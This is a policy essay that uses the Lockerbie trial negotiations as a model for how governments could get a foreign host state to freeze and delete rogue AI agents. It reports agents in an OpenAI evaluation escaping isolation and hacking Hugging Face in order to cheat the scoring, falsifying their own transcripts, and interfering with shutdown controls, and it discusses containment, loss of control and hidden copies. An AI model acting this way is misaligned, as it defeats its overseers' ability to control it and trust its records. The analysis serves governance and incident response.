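The financial cost is the easiest to measure. The Lockerbie trial and appeal cost roughly $106 million, including $16 million to convert the Dutch base and more than $62 million in operating costs, according to Arzt. Investigating and prosecuting the case cost an estimated $426 million more, but a trial in Scotland would also have required most of that spending.

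Arzt also mentions workers at the airport in Malta who refused to testify. Their evidence might have implicated Fhimah, the acquitted suspect, who had been Libyan Arab Airlines' station manager there. Their refusal was a serious loss for the prosecution, but a trial in Scotland would not have prevented it.

The formula also angered some of the victims' families. On the day the suspects arrived, Susan Cohen, whose daughter had died on the plane, said it was "sickening to see this passed off as justice". She objected that Qadhafi would be free of sanctions without being held accountable. Other relatives, including Jim Swire, had campaigned for this kind of trial, so a requesting state should not assume that victims all want the same thing.

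Lord Hardie, Scotland's chief prosecutor, knew that critics could call the plan "a sell-out to Libya or alleged terrorists". Aust objected that the plan might seem to let terrorism suspects choose where and how to stand trial. It could also imply that they would not have had a fair trial in Scotland. The suspects did get much of what they had asked for, including a trial without a jury.

Arzt compares this to plea bargaining, in which defendants often obtain concessions over their trial and sentence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because many European legal systems use such bargains much less than American courts do. She also sees an important difference in that a state, rather than the suspect, decides on the surrender, and sanctions put a whole population under pressure.

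She is more troubled by the charge of selective justice, since a special court is likely to exist only for crimes that powerful governments care about. She answers that almost nothing about the Lockerbie trial was special except its location. That understates the loss of the jury and does not explain why other victims of terrorism should have no such court. Hardie gave a simpler defence, that the choice was between a Scottish trial abroad and no trial, which he said was "no choice at all".

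The hardest drawback to judge is that the precedent may encourage other hosts to hold out for better terms. Six months after the Libyan suspects reached the Netherlands, the Taliban proposed a panel of scholars from three countries, but there is no evidence that they were copying Libya. Other hosts could also have seen that the neutral court convicted one of the men, and that the sanctions were still only suspended two years later. Arzt wonders whether this would deter the next ruler in Qadhafi's position from surrendering suspects. If it did, keeping the sanctions formally in place after the handover may have made later suspects harder to obtain.

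## How AI agents on a state's territory differ from a fugitive

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets the model act, for example by running commands on a computer. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run many agents from it at once. Developers such as OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret and run those models on computers they own or rent, so they can stop an agent if they notice it misbehaving.

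Agents could end up running outside their developer's control if a spy agency stole the weights, if a customer with its own copy lost track of what its agents were doing, or if the agents got into computers that the developer does not manage. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, which agents have already done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

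The harm has already crossed borders. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) describes agents that got into Australian government websites, and *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (Euronews, 2026) describes failed attempts in two other countries. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that by October a database in Vienna had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, in some of which agents interfered with shutdown controls. But no government appears to have refused another's demand to shut such agents down, so the comparison with fugitives must rely on incidents inside companies, exercises and theory.

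### What the host could give up

A state that wanted to stop agents running in a foreign data centre could make several demands, separately or together.

| Demand | What it would achieve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the running agents | Ends the immediate harm | The host can restart them while it has the weights |
| Delete the weights | Prevents a restart from that copy | Other copies may exist, and investigators lose evidence |
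| Hand over the weights | Lets the requesting state study the model | The recipient gains the model's abilities, and the host may keep a copy |
| Give up the logs | Shows what the agents did and who directed them | The logs may be incomplete, or may expose the host's own secrets |
| Seize the computers | Removes the means of running the agents there | Someone can run the same weights elsewhere |

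*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which permanently removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would bring back the original danger. A host state could therefore appear cooperative by switching the agents off while keeping everything it needed to restart them.

The paper sets out three levels of response. The lowest relies on closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next adds network shutdowns, cutting off computing power and a coordinated international effort. The highest allows for shutting down power grids and other vital services. The framework is conceptual and covers only catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It does not address diplomacy, although Gruetzemacher warns that dealing with a system established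 in several countries will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

### Why a host might keep the agents

Some hosts would benefit from the agents. A government might use them to spy, or take a share of what a criminal group earned with them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists several attacks that already relied on AI agents, including a 2026 attack on Taiwan that investigators suspect China-linked groups carried out. For such a host, K (the value of keeping what its accusers want) would be high, and no change of wording would outweigh it.

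K could still fall if the agents began to frighten the people using them. In May 2026, according to Just Security, analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that operators could lose control of highly autonomous hacking agents if the agents pursued the wrong goals, an adversary exploited them, or many of them failed together. A government whose own networks were at risk would have a reason to stop the agents even without foreign pressure.

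A host that profits from the agents will probably deny any connection with whoever runs them, but that denial could now make it easier for American companies to attack computers on its territory. A US presidential memorandum of 2026 orders a programme in which authorised American companies will conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under government supervision. The programme excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, but only if American intelligence shows the link.

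Negotiation is more promising when the host state merely tolerates the agents. They may run in a commercial data centre whose owner knows them only as a customer who pays on time, and most of their victims may live abroad. The state then gains little from keeping them, and the main obstacle is the loss of face from being seen to obey. Nigeria was in a similar position by 2006, when it had little left to gain from sheltering Charles Taylor.

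Other governments may have no use for the agents but distrust the accuser. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that many countries developing AI are guarding against the US using their dependence on its technology as leverage. Both sources discuss access to American technology, not demands to shut down agents, but a government with these worries could easily see such a demand as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. In the model, this raises E, the harm the government expects after complying. Stanford FSI suggests that attitudes could change if powerful models caused serious damage across borders.

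### Days instead of years

The best evidence on speed comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

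OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. The first message on their main message board dates from the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

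Within those few days, according to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face publicly reported a breach.

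In the Lockerbie talks, one round of written questions could take longer than this entire attack. Any formula for stopping agents would have to be ready beforehand, or the host would have to switch them off while the governments argued. Not every case would be so urgent. An operation against Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude model, began in December 2025 and lasted a month. If someone noticed a slower operation like that one, diplomats might have time to act against it.

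OpenAI was also responsible for the problem and wanted to solve it. A foreign government would first have to persuade the host state, which might be willing but unable to act quickly. Even the United States could be in that position. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway system fast enough. Officials might not know where it was running, a court order would take time, and backup generators kept data centres powered when the grid connection failed in two recent events.

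The paper covers only American law, and other governments may have stronger emergency powers. But its findings mean a requesting state should not treat every delay as bad faith. American officials had good reason to doubt the Taliban when they said they could not find bin Laden, but a government that says it cannot find an AI agent may well be telling the truth.

### Copies elsewhere

Libya no longer had the two Lockerbie suspects once it put them on a plane, but a host that hands over a copy of a model's weights still has the original, and other people may have copies too.

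Even a developer can fail to find every running version of its own models. OpenAI says that by 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models behind most of the attack, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July they found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI was searching its own computers and had strong reason to be thorough. Foreign inspectors in a reluctant host country would probably miss more, as inspectors did with Syria's chemical weapons.

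An AI agent has many possible hiding places because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to train it. They also concede that cutting the power would achieve little if the agent could quickly start again elsewhere.

A concession by one host may therefore be worth little unless the others make it too. If three states hold copies, each can argue that deleting its own would be pointless while the other two keep theirs. But a government that receives the same request as its neighbours has less reason to feel singled out, which lowers F. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, deletion achieves almost nothing, and the only useful demand is to stop the agents that are running.

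### Deletion instead of a trial

Washington wanted bin Laden tried in court. A state requesting action against AI agents mainly wants the harm to stop, and nobody has to prove that an agent is guilty before switching it off. There would be no dispute about juries or prisons like the one over the Lockerbie suspects. The host could delete the weights on its own territory without handing anything to its accusers.

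The agents' motives still matter for choosing a response. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents, and planned, increasingly drastic steps against a system deliberately undermining human control. The Hugging Face agents fit neither description neatly. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

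The requesting state does have to prove where the agents came from. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) show how much can depend on this in *Infinite Potential*, which reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour crisis exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The four groups had 11 to 14 members each. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the others were analysts.

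The participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, they faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks.

The players said that if China had launched the attack, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would need to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult. All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, and plans for reaching other governments at short notice.

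A host that was wrongly accused could therefore be treated as an attacker, so it would have good reason to insist on evidence. Its request would be more serious than that of the Taliban, who kept asking for proof after the Americans had sent it. The exercise is less informative about what a host would do with the evidence, because everyone played an American official and nobody had to decide whether China, or any other government, should agree to help.

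The players also wanted to capture and study versions of the model, which deletion would prevent. OpenAI kept the weights of the model that did most of the attacking in restricted storage, but it did not let METR's investigators question it, so they had to reconstruct its behaviour from records. A requesting state might reasonably prefer a sealed copy to be preserved, though it would then have to agree with the host on a custodian.

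Logs are an imperfect substitute. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. All the falsifications it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators also agreed to limits with OpenAI, which set the dates and could remove non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they mention.

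Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that the inquiry was too small and too narrow, and one denied that it was independent. The criticism of its scope is fair, because the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's systems after the period it studied. But OpenAI had invited the investigators in and twice asked them back to see more data. A government whose spies had used the agents would be far less open, because the logs could expose its operations. It might agree to delete the agents' weights long before it agreed to release the logs.

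Demands to punish the developers of AI agents would bring back the ordinary problems of extradition. Mawson reports calls to jail developers whose agents cause harm. If the requesting state also wants the developers, the host may refuse even to stop the agents, because it expects to be asked for its citizens next.

### Who would receive the weights

A government that receives a model's weights gains the model's capabilities, just as one that receives enriched uranium can use it. But the sender of a model can keep using it too, so handing over the weights without deleting the sender's copy would leave two governments with a dangerous model instead of one.

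A host might worry about what the recipient would do with a model. The one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had been trained by OpenAI to be persistent and to work with other agents, abilities that would also be useful to an intelligence service. Just Security cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, use Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. A host aware of those reports could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a model sent there for safekeeping.

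How much the host would lose by surrendering the agents depends on who built the model. If the agents run on weights stolen from an American company, returning a copy gives the Americans nothing new. If a company in the host country developed the model, handing over the weights would give a foreign government that company's most valuable secret.

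## What a state hosting AI agents could be offered

A host that will not hand over a model's weights may still agree to stop the agents running on them. The face-saving devices in the earlier cases have rough equivalents that could make this easier. No government appears to have offered any of these to a host, so most of the table is inferred from what worked in cases involving suspects and weapons. The last column shows where published proposals contain something similar.

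| Offer to the host | Nearest precedent | Fear it answers | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical panel examines the agents in a neutral country | The Scottish court in the Netherlands | The accuser will judge its own case | Inference |
| The host orders the shutdown under its own law while outsiders watch | Habré's trial in Dakar | Looking obedient | Inference, with a published legal argument |
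| A third state holds the weights, or witnesses see the host destroy them | Iran's uranium in Russia, Syria's chemicals | A rival will gain the model | Inference, with published work on secure hardware |
| A letter limits what inspectors may look at | Annan's letter to Qadhafi | Inspectors will find other secrets | Published, for data centres in general |
| The host admits no fault | The 2013 resolution on Syria, which named no culprit | Blame and claims for damages | Inference |
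| The host receives other computing services | Reactor fuel for Iran | Losing something useful | Published, as a reason to join a treaty |
| Penalties stop automatically | The sanctions on Libya | The accusers will add new demands | Inference |

### Examination and shutdown

A panel could settle whether the agents on the host's territory caused the damage, which is the question an accused government has most reason to raise. It could also establish who directed the agents and whether they had sent copies elsewhere. It should not certify that they are safe to restart. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful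 systems.

The panel would fail if the host saw its members as the accuser's employees, which is a real danger because many leading specialists work for American companies. Letting the host name one member and veto the chair would help. The panel could also fail if its evidence were unreliable, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own transcripts. A host could also use the panel to delay, as Senegal's President Wade did with the African Union's mandate. The terms should therefore set a date for the findings, and the hosted agents should stay switched off until then.

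If the host's own regulator or court orders the shutdown, its leader can say that the country enforced its law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a legal reason to cite. It argues that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from an AI system that no human controls, and that a state must deal with threats from its territory to people abroad. The second point relies on an analogy with what the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said about environmental damage. The argument would help less against agents that only stole money.

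Outsiders would also have to confirm that the host had carried out the order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which operators would have to switch off their AI chips where other monitoring gives too little assurance, and inspectors on site would keep checking that the chips stayed off. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, but this method would work equally well for a few racks of machines running agents. However, inspectors would see only the machines the host showed them, so a reluctant host could switch off a token group, much as Germany tried only a handful of the men the Allies had accused.

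### Custody or destruction of the weights

Destroying the weights would reassure a host that no rival will gain the model, but it would not fully reassure the accuser. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Developers train a model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions, so copies accumulate before anyone uses it. Even tamper-proof records might miss a copy that someone extracted from the hardware. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

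Barnett is mainly concerned with developers, who have the most opportunities to keep a copy. A commercial data centre that rented machines to a customer would probably have fewer copies, so destroying them would achieve more. In either case, destruction removes the copies investigators have found and gives the host's leader a visible act to point to. The requesting state should not treat it as proof that the model is gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which a rogue AI system kills hundreds of people through a cyberattack and the world's governments then shut down and delete every copy. The story covers the deletion in one sentence, although deletion would be the hardest part.

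Giving a model's weights to a third state would preserve evidence that would be lost if they were destroyed. The closest published idea is in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda which suggests that specially secured hardware could hold weights and help states verify one another's promises about how they use a model, though it acknowledges that such hardware is not a complete solution. The weights could be encrypted and the key split between the host and the custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. The custodian would still need to convince the host that it could resist pressure from a powerful ally, and the host might have kept another copy. Russia was a safe custodian for Iran's uranium partly because it didn't need more uranium. The equivalent for weights would be a state that already has access to equally capable models, or one with too little computing power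 to benefit from the weights.

### Secrets, blame and payment

In his letter to Qadhafi, Annan promised that nobody would use the suspects against Qadhafi's regime. A letter to a state hosting AI agents could list the machines, customers and dates that inspectors may examine, and bar inspectors from sharing anything else they see. Scher and colleagues would similarly give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. They cite a Cold War missile treaty that let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving a factory but not enter it. They admit that unequal rules may look unfair. The greater danger is that a host would declare every relevant machine sensitive, or that agents would move to the protected ones. The two sides should publish the letter at once, because the secrecy around Annan's letter led victims' families to suspect an immunity deal.

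A host will find it easier to act if the agreement does not treat the shutdown as an admission of responsibility. The agreement could describe the shutdown as a response to a technical incident and state that it does not settle who was responsible. Victims would reasonably object if this also ended their claims, so the agreement should preserve them. Mandela's 2001 suggestion that Libya might pay compensation voluntarily shows how a host could later pay without accepting legal liability. The risk is that a government that had run the agents itself would escape blame and try again.

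A host could be offered substitute computing if its hospitals or companies relied on the same data centre as the agents. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure among the benefits that could draw states into their treaty. The United States could offer such access, since it restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China and briefly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models. But The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated in September that he saw no reason to ease the chip restrictions. A host might also refuse American services because Washington could cut them off later. Services from a third country would avoid that problem. Offering them would also test the host's motives, because a government that only wanted to keep its hospitals running should accept.

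Penalties should stop once outsiders have confirmed something they can check quickly, such as when a mediator reports that the machines are off. If relief depended on the panel's view of who was to blame, the host would have a reason to obstruct the panel. The Libyan formula worked because restoring the sanctions would have taken a new vote in the Security Council. A single government can restore its own export controls much more easily, and the United States has already withdrawn relief it had granted Iran. If the agents reappear, the two sides will disagree about whether the host hid a copy or never knew of it. The agreement should therefore say that a copy found elsewhere does not by itself restore the penalties, provided the host helps to remove it.

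### A hypothetical case, day by day

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off hospitals in one country from their patient records, and investigators trace it to AI agents in a commercial data centre abroad. A customer rented the machines under a false name. The host government had no part in the attack, but it distrusts the requesting state and has said publicly that it does not take orders from that state.

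The first step is a freeze, an order that stops the agents and seals the machines without deleting anything or letting foreigners inspect them. It has to come before talks because agents can copy themselves while diplomats negotiate. One stage of the Hugging Face attack took under 13 hours. The days in this timetable are illustrative, but the order of the steps follows from that speed.

| Time | Step | Reason for the timing |
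|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | The two governments exchange round-the-clock contacts and agree on a standard freeze; the host gives an agency the legal power to order one | Nobody can draft these terms in an afternoon |
| Day 1, first hours | The requesting state sends the machines' addresses and technical signs of the attack, and asks only for a freeze | A demand for the weights or the operators would start an argument |
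| Day 1, by evening | The host cuts the machines' outside connections, saves their memory and logs, and stops the agents | An open connection lets copies leave, and switching off too early destroys evidence |
| Day 2 | A witness confirms that the machines are off; both governments warn other states and cloud companies | Copies elsewhere may still be running |
| Day 3 | A mediator takes over; the sides name the panel and sign the letter on inspection | The agents on these machines can no longer do harm |
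| Days 4 to 8 | The panel examines a sealed copy and the logs | Evidence from the freeze is available |
| Day 9 | The panel reports whether the agents match the attack | A fixed date prevents stalling |
| Day 10 | The host orders a permanent shutdown and destroys its copies before witnesses; one sealed copy goes into custody; penalties stop | Both sides perform on the same day |
| Days 11 to 40 | The search for copies continues; substitute computing begins | Neither prevents immediate harm |
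| Later | Investigators pursue the operators; the governments discuss compensation and the formal end of penalties | These disputes can take years without putting more patients at risk |

The requesting state can ask for a freeze before offering anything, even though the hosts in the other cases secured their terms first, because a host can recover most of what it gives up in a freeze. Libya kept its two suspects under house arrest for years while it argued about where they should stand trial, and a freeze would serve the same purpose. The requesting state could further reduce the burden on the host by promising to pay the data centre's other customers for lost time if the panel cleared the machines. It should also promise to impose no new penalties while the freeze lasts.

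Each side needs a penalty for stalling. If the requesting state has not supplied its evidence by day 4, the freeze should lapse. If the host blocks the panel, the freeze should continue until the panel has finished. The host could still break the agreement by reconnecting the machines, but a witness on site would see it happen.

Copies elsewhere are harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher warns that a system resisting human control might leave dormant copies on other devices. A freeze in one country might also alert copies in another. If investigators already know of several hosts, they should send all of them the same request and ask them to act at the same hour.

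Published proposals for handling incidents contain parts of this timetable. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require AI companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would then coordinate containment. It compares this with American nuclear plants, which must report to their regulator within one to 24 hours depending on severity. The plan covers a government and its own companies, so it would need an added link to foreign governments. A 24-hour limit would also have been too long for the fastest stage of the Hugging Face attack.

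*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for when a government should call for international help. The theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control is enough, even before anyone has shown harm. The paper borrows this approach from the World Health Organization, which requires states to report a single case of smallpox. California's law, by contrast, counts the theft of weights as a critical incident only after death, injury or property damage.

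A freeze needs a trigger like the one Gomez and colleagues propose, because waiting for proof of harm would use up the first day. Yet when they applied their criteria to ten incidents, the one involving a misaligned autonomous agent produced only an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support. They also discarded a military case, because existing regulations exclude military AI. A host could exploit that gap by claiming the agents belonged to its armed forces.

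### Who could mediate

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its technical expertise and its relations with the European Union, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). But within days he had announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). A host that feared Washington would wonder whether a British inspector's notes would end up there. Britain is better placed to play Prince Bandar's part in the Lockerbie talks than to inspect, using its access to persuade the Americans that a host has done enough.

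Some hosts would prefer a Chinese-led body. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries, not including the United States, agreed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. A member could take advice from that organisation more easily than from London, just as Qadhafi could take advice from Mandela. But the organisation is less than five months old, and it would have to persuade Washington that it was not protecting a member.

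El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Small states like these can chair talks without raising suspicion that they want the weights for their own AI companies. A UN envoy could also certify compliance, as Annan did for Libya, but could not suspend the penalties if they were American export controls.

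China and the United States agreed in September to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports the agreement alongside plans for better communication between their armed forces. The two governments did not need to agree on the channel's name, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

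This channel cannot replace a mediator, because the two governments using it may be the accuser and the accused. It could still carry a request for a freeze within minutes, or let one government ask the other to press a friendly host. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so neither government has to act on the other's messages.

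| Candidate | What the requesting state would have to believe | What the host would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | It will report bad news about a host it has helped | It will not pass secrets to Washington |
| The Chinese-led organisation | It will not shield members or obtain the weights for China | It will defend the host's interests even when Beijing wants a deal |
| A UN envoy | The envoy has competent technical staff | The accuser will honour the envoy's report |
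| The US-China channel | The other side is not using the incident to gather intelligence | The two powers will not settle the matter over its head |

No single mediator is likely to have the full trust of both sides. In the Lockerbie case, the United Nations, a friend of Libya and a friend of the United States divided the work, and a similar combination seems more promising than looking for one ideal mediator. The combination must be ready before an incident, because Mandela's mediation took years and the timetable gives a mediator only until day 3.

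### Threatened sabotage or negotiated rules

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely more on threats. They argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation will deter it. The possible measures escalate from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. In their view, treaties that no one is prepared to enforce are worthless. They wrote mainly about rival governments' AI projects, so applying the argument to agents in a data centre is an inference. But they also warn that one capable agent could copy itself across data centres, after which "there may be no wrestling back control".

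The one clear advantage of sabotage is speed. Disabling a site may save lives if the agents are attacking hospitals, the host refuses a freeze, and investigators know of no other site. The historical cases also support part of the argument about enforcement. The Allies got little from Germany after 1920 because they were unwilling to use force, and Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons under a threat of air strikes.

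Deterrence by sabotage faces serious objections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence requires clear red lines and the ability and will to act when someone crosses them. Deterrence also largely requires AI projects secure enough to keep criminals from stealing the models but open enough for foreign governments to observe and sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state without the means for cyber sabotage may see few other ways to ensure its survival, which could lead to nuclear escalation. It also predicts that such deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. It doesn't reject deterrence outright, since an unrestrained race also risks escalation.

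Sabotage has further drawbacks when used against AI agents. An attack on one data centre leaves copies elsewhere untouched and may destroy the logs that show where they are. It also makes a later concession more humiliating for the host, as the American missile strikes of 1998 probably did for Mullah Omar. The host would then have less reason to help find the remaining copies, which would be much harder to find without the host's help.

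The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed set of negotiated rules. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training, locates AI chips and inspects how their owners use them. States that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss shared off-switches and inspections that protect secrets. Both proposals include inspection and force, but they differ in which they rely on more.

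Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is much looser. Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It has four aims:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
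4. AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20, the group of major economies, meets in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and will host its summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

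Burnham hopes to bring governments together on AI as Gordon Brown did on banking rules when he hosted the G20 after the financial crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions within the British government as obstacles. Trump rejects global AI rules altogether. In September, all G20 members endorsed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

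As announced, the Compact does not specify what a government must do when agents on its territory attack another country. A duty to freeze them for a fixed period would fill that gap. It might also survive American objections, because an existing cybersecurity agency could carry it out without a new regulator. The United States would benefit as a likely target of such attacks, but as the home of many AI companies it would also have to accept requests from other countries. Washington would be more reluctant to agree to that obligation, but it would keep other governments from seeing the duty as a disguised American demand.

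### The objection that this rewards hosting

Critics could say that a government that tolerates dangerous agents would receive computing services and relief from penalties, while its law-abiding neighbours received nothing. Other governments might then become careless about who rents their machines, or keep agents running until someone offered them more. The British government had a similar worry over Lockerbie, and Libya did get better terms by holding out.

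Most of the offers would not make the host state richer. These include a neutral panel, an order under the host's own law, a limit on inspection and the absence of an admission. Suspending penalties at most returns the host to its position before the dispute. Substitute computing is the only offer that gives it a new material benefit, and the requesting state can restrict that computing to hospitals and other lawful users who lost service, for no longer than they need to find another supplier.

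Governments can also remove the advantage of holding out by publishing terms in advance that get worse the longer a host waits. A host that froze the agents on the first day would get the full offer. One that waited more than three days would lose the substitute computing, and after ten days the requesting state would no longer promise to withhold new penalties. The schedule would have to allow for hosts that acted honestly but slowly, perhaps by counting the days from when they received usable evidence.

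This would not deter a government that earned more from the agents than it would lose to any penalty. Such a government would refuse the offer, so the offer would not reward it. If it later changed its mind, it should receive no computing services, but letting it stop the agents without confessing might still be worth angering the victims.
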